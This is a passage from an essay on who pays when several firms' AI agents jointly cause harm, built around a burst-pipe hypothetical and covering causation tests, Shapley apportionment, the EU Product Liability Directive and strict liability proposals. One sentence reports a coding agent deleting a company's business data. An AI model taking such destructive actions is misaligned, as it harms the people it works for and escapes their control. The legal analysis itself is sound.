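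The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS test to get around this problem. Under the test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. The recommendations from firms A and B were enough to lower the heat, and firm A's was a necessary part of that pair, so it counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other two firms. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this test with a mathematical definition of causation he developed with Judea Pearl.

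Neither definition measures how responsible each contributor is. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* therefore defines an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the original heating case, N is 0, so each firm's degree is 1. In the thermostat case, one other agent would first have to withdraw its recommendation, so N is 1 and each firm's degree is 1/2.

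The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among contributors. It adds the firms one at a time, charges each for the damage it adds when it joins, and averages the charges over every possible order. Three firms can join in six orders. If all three agents are needed, the last firm to join adds the whole €90,000, and each firm is last in two of the six orders. In the thermostat case, the second firm to join adds the whole amount, and each firm is second in two of the six orders. Each firm's share is therefore one third in both cases. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, by Ferey and Dehez, applies this method to cases with more causes than the harm required.

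| | All three agents needed | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|
| "But for" test | every firm meets it | no firm meets it |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Shapley share | 1/3 each (€30,000) | 1/3 each (€30,000) |

A court could not simply adopt either set of numbers. The degrees of responsibility do not add up to one, so using them as shares would produce a total bill of €270,000 in the original case and €135,000 in the thermostat case. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives that were available. The Shapley shares add up to one, but they measure only each agent's effect on the outcome, so they would still be equal if firm C had ignored ten earlier complaints about frozen flats.

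*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) distinguishes between dividing damage by causation and dividing it by degree of misconduct, and uses a weighted version of the Shapley value that can reflect both. However, somebody still has to choose the weights, and when all three agents were necessary for the harm, weights of 50, 30 and 20 simply produce shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent.

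Chockler and Halpern's separate measure of blame is closer to negligence, because it depends on what someone believed before acting. It averages the person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. If firm B thought its request would be decisive in causing a burst pipe in one home out of 10,000 and harmless in the rest, its degree of blame would be 0.0001. The resident's lawyer would argue that firm B should have known the risk was higher. Chockler and Halpern describe the same kind of argument about a doctor who did not know a drug's side effects but should have.

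### Dividing the €90,000

Courts often divide a loss by comparing the fault of those who caused it, but *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* points out that they do not always follow clear and consistent principles. Suppose a court finds all three firms liable and puts, say, 50% of the fault on firm A, 30% on firm B and 20% on firm C, which is insolvent and cannot pay anything.

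| | Share of fault | Pays if each firm owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | €45,000 | €56,250 |
| Firm B | 30% | €27,000 | €33,750 |
| Firm C (insolvent) | 20% | €0 | €0 |
| Resident receives | | €72,000 | €90,000 |

Under joint and several liability, whichever of firms A and B pays the resident the full €90,000 can then seek a contribution from the other. The last column assumes that they split firm C's missing €18,000 in proportion to their own fault. Firm B might object that it could initially have to pay the full amount for a loss that was only 30% its fault. The usual answer is that somebody has to bear the risk that firm C cannot pay, and the resident was not at fault. The choice of rule matters more when the insolvent firm has a larger share of the fault. If firm C had been 50% at fault, the resident would have received only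 €45,000 without joint and several liability.

Both results assume that she has proved all three firms liable. If she can prove a case only against firm C, she receives nothing under either rule.

### How far existing law reaches

Most of the IMDA group thought that the common law, which judges develop case by case, could handle many disputes about AI agents with some adaptation. Its members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta as well as academics and lawyers in private practice, though the paper does not represent their institutions' positions. The group expected serious practical difficulties, especially for consumers, who would have to pay for technical evidence and might not get access to a firm's code. Some members pointed out that courts have dealt with complicated evidence before, while others thought AI agents were unlike anything courts had handled. The group's main hypothetical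 involved only one agent, supplied by a chain of firms, so its cautious optimism is weak evidence of how the common law would handle harms that arise between several firms' agents.

Anita Srinivasan, who is not the Srinivasan of *Aligning AI Teams*, addressed that situation in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. She considers a chain in which one company's agent passes work to a second company's agent, which then calls on a third. Under the component-parts doctrine in product liability, courts distinguish the maker of a part from the firm that assembles the product. This assumes that someone chose the parts in advance, but agents can choose one another while running. Employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's actions, but there may be no human who authorised this particular chain. The rules on joint wrongdoers could apply in theory, but without a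 record of each handoff the victim may be unable to show what any one firm contributed.

Her first two objections fit the heating case less well than they fit her own example. In the heating case, no agent hired another, and each firm authorised its own agent. The component-parts doctrine is of little use to the resident because there was no assembled product. Employer liability, even if a court extended it to software, would connect each agent to its firm without showing that anyone had done wrong. The objection about joint wrongdoers applies directly. On this point Srinivasan and the IMDA group agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both see proof as a central problem. But she wants legislators to require records before serious harms occur, while much of the group was willing to let courts adapt the law gradually. Judges can order a firm to disclose its logs, but if the firm never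 kept them, it may be too late to create them.

Another option is agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) finds it useful for identifying problems such as hidden information and divided loyalty. The heat pump agent, for instance, arguably serves both firm C and the resident. But Kolt argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling human agents, may not work for AI agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at great speed and scale. The IMDA group briefly considered agency law but decided to concentrate on contract and negligence.

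*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful and points to corporate law, which holds a company liable as a single entity, so victims do not have to work out which employee did what. This works because a company has its own assets and legal identity. Firms A, B and C have not formed such an entity, so legislators would have to create a comparable structure for them.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) takes the most pessimistic view. It says that when a failure spreads through a network of well-behaved agents, there is no proximate cause, which negligence law requires and which means a cause closely enough connected to the harm to justify liability. This seems too strong for the burst pipe, where a court could reasonably treat firm C's decision to lower the heat as a proximate cause. The paper is more persuasive about harms that are visible only in statistics. If the three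 agents had instead added €3 to the heating bill of each of 100,000 homes, the total loss would be €300,000, but no resident could easily show that her own bill was affected, and few would sue over €3.

The hardest case for existing law is when every firm took reasonable care and the pipes burst anyway, because under negligence law the resident then bears the whole loss. The IMDA group encountered the same problem in its own hypothetical, and its members disagreed about whether strict liability would be a suitable answer.

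## New liability rules and proposals for interacting agents

In the European Union, the resident may soon be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for the damage their defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

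Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the rules into national law. Until they do, the resident generally cannot enforce the directive against another private party, because a directive binds governments. If her government is late, she might have to sue the state for the losses caused by the delay.

A heat pump sold in 2024 is still covered by the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software counts as a product. But a software update, or an AI system's continued learning, can change a product so much that the law treats it as newly marketed. If firm C added an AI agent to an old heat pump in 2027, the new rules could therefore apply.

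### When an agent is defective

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Both points appear in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open the law. The recitals also exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from what counts as a product. Firm B may therefore argue that its agent sent the heat pump only information. The resident would answer that her complaint is about the software that composed the request, and the text allows both readings.

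A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. It is therefore no defence that each agent behaved as its firm specified, because a specification can be unsafe. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe either. Courts must consider how other products could foreseeably affect the one in question, including through interconnection, as in the recitals' example of a smart home. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

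The interconnection rule puts the most pressure on firm C, because it concerns the effects other products may have on the product being assessed, and the heat pump's agent was the one receiving messages. When assessing the other two agents, a court could still consider how they affected the heat pump, since it must take all circumstances into account, but the rule does not mention a product's effects on other products.

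| | Why its agent might be defective | The firm's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A | It asked for minimal heating without mentioning that someone was at home | Any safe heating system keeps pipes from freezing, whatever it is told |
| Firm B | It asked homes to use no power overnight in freezing weather | A properly designed heat pump would have treated frost protection as an exception |
| Firm C | It let an occupied flat freeze on the strength of two messages | The other agents misled it |

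Deciding what other agents might foreseeably do to a heat pump is close to deciding what a careful manufacturer would have foreseen, so some of the arguments about negligence also apply here. The main difference is whose knowledge counts. A firm can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the product was under its control. Not having tested its agent alongside a competitor's therefore does not help the firm. Member states may remove this defence for specific categories of products. A manufacturer who still controls a product's software cannot avoid liability by showing that a software defect arose after the sale.

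### What the resident must prove

The resident must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order a firm she is suing to disclose relevant evidence. Photographs of the pipes and a reading showing the heating set to 4°C would probably be enough. The court can make the firm compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form, while protecting trade secrets. If the firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective.

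This only partly solves the problem of logs split among several firms. The directive does not regulate evidence held by third parties or disclosure before a trial, so both depend on national law. If the resident sues only firm C, its log might reveal that firms A and B sent the messages, and she could then try to bring them into the case. The three-year limit for starting a claim would not have run out by then, because it begins only when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable firm. She must also start any claim within ten years of the product being marketed.

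The directive also requires courts to presume that a product is defective if it lacks a legally required ability to log its operation.

They must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, such as a glass bottle exploding. The resident would say that a heat pump freezing an occupied flat is just as obvious. Firm C would reply that the pump worked as designed and acted on bad information. If the court agreed with firm C, she could still argue that technical complexity made her case excessively difficult to prove. She would then have to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, and would not have to explain how the AI system works.

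Once she has established a defect, the court presumes causation if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. Pipes typically burst when a heating fault lets a flat freeze. The firms can try to rebut all these presumptions. Even so, the lower standard could make the automated tracing methods more useful, since they would only have to help show what is likely.

### Who pays, and for which losses

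If only the heat pump is defective, firm C owes the resident the full €90,000, even if firms A and B contributed to the harm, because the acts of third parties do not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A court can reduce the amount if the victim was at fault, for instance by negligently failing to install an update. If more than one agent is defective, the firms responsible for the defective agents are jointly and severally liable. None of them can exclude this liability in its terms of use.

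Firm C might also have to answer for defects in firm A's assistant. The European Union treats a digital service as a component of a product if the product needs the service to perform one of its functions and the manufacturer supplied the service or consented to its connection. One of the examples in the recitals is a voice assistant that controls other products. But a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others. If firm C sells its heat pump with firm A's assistant as an advertised feature, it is probably responsible for both. If the pump just accepts messages from any agent, firm C is responsible only for how well the pump handles them. Somewhat oddly, a firm can therefore reduce its responsibility for other companies' agents by having less to do with those companies.

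The directive also does not cover many losses. Only natural persons can claim for their own losses, and they cannot claim for the defective product itself or for property used only for professional purposes. The resident could therefore recover the cost of repairing a flat she owns, but not of replacing a defective heat pump. If her insurer paid for the repairs, it could take over her claim. PocketOS, the company whose business data a coding agent deleted, could not claim under the directive. Nor could 100,000 households that each paid €3 too much for heating, because purely financial losses do not trigger liability.

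The resident also gets nothing under the directive if no agent is found to be defective. Courts judge each product individually, and nobody sold the three agents as a single product. She could still sue for breach of contract or negligence. The directive's article on compensation schemes lets member states help victims who cannot recover from anyone, but it covers only damage from defective products. The recitals leave countries free to compensate people in other ways, as some already do for harm from medicines that were not defective. In the case of the burst pipes, a court seems likely to find at least one agent defective, because a minimum temperature is such an obvious safety feature for a heat pump.

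### Narrower steps in California and the United Kingdom

California has made a smaller change. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains. Firm C could not argue in its defense that its agent had decided on its own to lower the heat. It could still argue that the other agents' messages were the real cause, or that it had taken reasonable care.

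Srinivasan objects that when three companies' systems interact, the law does not specify which company loses the defence. But the words she quotes seem to deny it to all three. The more serious gap is that the law does not determine which of them must pay.

In the United Kingdom, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 they issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which would include the household assistant. According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement covers the regulators' current work, their plans to collaborate and how existing legal frameworks apply to such agents. The regulators also set out what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market in a letter to ministers on 16 November,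 published by the DRCF (2026). Regulators' statements can influence firms, but they do not give the resident a new right to compensation. The energy regulator, Ofgem, is not a member of the forum, although firm B's agent belongs to an energy supplier.

### Proposals that need a chain of command

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) consider how agents should hand tasks to other agents. They worry that a small misunderstanding can spread through a long chain if each agent passes on instructions without thinking about them. One of their remedies is the "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. In practice, the liability would fall on a firm behind that agent. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for tasks that cannot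 be undone, such as deleting a database.

The closest thing to delegation in the heating case is the assistant's request to the heat pump's agent. A firebreak at that point would require firm A either to accept liability for the consequences or to ask the resident whether to keep heating to a minimum. She would probably have said yes, since she wanted to save money and the energy supplier's request had not yet arrived. Her approval would have released firm A from liability without protecting the pipes. Firm B's agent delegated nothing on her behalf, so it is unclear where a firebreak would apply to it.

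Tomašev and colleagues make a related suggestion in the same paper that fits better: agents should question a request that looks safe but is ambiguous in context, or ask a human to verify it. The heat pump's agent could have messaged the resident to ask whether anyone was at home. This might have prevented the damage, but it does not give a court a way to decide who must pay if the agent fails to ask.

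Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents. The log would record which agent acted, which developer built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. The rule would work equally well when no agent is in charge. In the EU, even a missing log could help an injured person, because a product without the required logging would be presumed defective.

Srinivasan lists three ways to divide liability: joint and several liability, shares in proportion to fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility. That developer could rebut the presumption with evidence. If firm A's assistant had recruited and instructed the other two agents, the resident would know to start with firm A. But nobody coordinated the three agents. Firm A's sent the first message, firm B's sent the last one, and firm C's made the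 final decision, so each firm could argue that another was in charge.

### Proposals that also work between equals

The working group convened by IMDA discussed, but did not recommend, making a defined group of firms strictly liable. A victim could claim from any member, and the members would then divide the cost according to their responsibility, including how much control each had. Dividing the cost could take a long time, so the law might require one member to pay first, based on its finances or its closeness to the harm.

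The group had in mind the firms behind a single agent, such as the model developer, the system provider and the deployer. Under that version of the rule, the resident would still have to choose among three separate groups of firms. To avoid this, legislators would have to extend the rule to every firm whose agent contributed to the harmful interaction. Firm C would then pay first if the choice depended on closeness to the harm, while firm B might pay first if it depended on financial strength. In either case, the resident would receive her money before the firms resolved their dispute.

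The legal scholar Anat Lior also starts from a network in *The AI Accident Network* (2021), treating the parties to an AI accident as connected points and using network theory to support strict liability. If the best-connected party in the heating case had to pay, who that was would depend on where the network's boundary was drawn. Within the flat, the heat pump's agent has the most connections, because both other agents sent it messages. Across the city, the supplier's agent has far more, since it communicates with thousands of homes. A legislator would need to set the boundary in advance, or the firms would argue over it instead of over who was at fault.

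| Proposal | If firm A's assistant directed the others | If the agents met as equals |
|---|---|---|
| Liability firebreaks | Firm A, unless a human gave fresh authority | Possibly nobody |
| Handoff logs | Evidence, but no rule on who pays | Evidence, but no rule on who pays |
| Presumption against the coordinator's developer | Firm A, unless it rebuts the presumption | Nobody |
| Strictly liable group | The member chosen to pay first | The same, if the group covers all three firms |
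| Liability of the best-connected party | Probably firm A | Firm B or C, depending on the boundary |

### The dispute over strict liability

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue more generally for judging conduct by objective standards. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, but AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. If liability required intention, people could escape it by leaving risky decisions to software. Ayres and Balkin would therefore hold the people and organisations behind AI to standards such as reasonable care or strict liability, or presume that they intended the foreseeable consequences.

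On this view, a court would compare the conduct of the heat pump's agent with what people may reasonably require of a heating controller, without needing to know what the agent "believed" about the flat. This avoids much of the difficulty the judges in *Quoine* had with a programmer's state of mind. But an objective standard does not settle whether firms that took reasonable care should pay, because negligence is also an objective standard.

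Some members of the IMDA group worried that strict liability would expose firms to unlimited claims. Unlike the damage from a defective kettle, harm from an agent may spread widely and unpredictably, so firms might stay out of some markets. The group considered limiting strict liability to high-risk uses or consumer cases, capping the amount, or covering only firms within one or two "hops" of the harm. A one-hop limit would include firms A and B, whose agents contacted the heat pump directly, but not a weather service that supplied data to firm B's agent. Such limits make the risk easier to insure but leave some victims with part of the loss.

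Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, has doubted that courts would adopt strict liability for AI agents. The IMDA group's discussions lend his view some support. Its members considered *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The ruling made landowners strictly liable for the escape of dangerous things. Some members thought the case was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, but others hesitated to call agents dangerous. Calo's doubt matters less where legislators act, as the EU's have. But the EU's rules still require a defect, and making firms pay for harm from agents that were not defective would be a considerably bigger step.

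The remaining objection is that strict liability weakens incentives to be careful. Users may become careless if somebody else always pays, though courts can limit this by reducing compensation for victims who were at fault. Some IMDA members also complained that firms that invest in testing would be treated the same as those that do not. Others replied that careful firms had still taken a known risk. An economic reply is that careful firms cause fewer accidents and so pay less.

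That reply is weaker when several firms share the loss. Suppose that a minimum-temperature feature would cost firm C €5 per home and remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a €90,000 loss. The feature would avoid an average loss of €9 per home, so a firm that had to pay for the whole loss would add it. If three firms always split the loss equally, firm C would save only €3 on average and would leave the feature out. Dividing the loss according to how much control each firm had could correct this, but only if firm C's share were more than about 56%.
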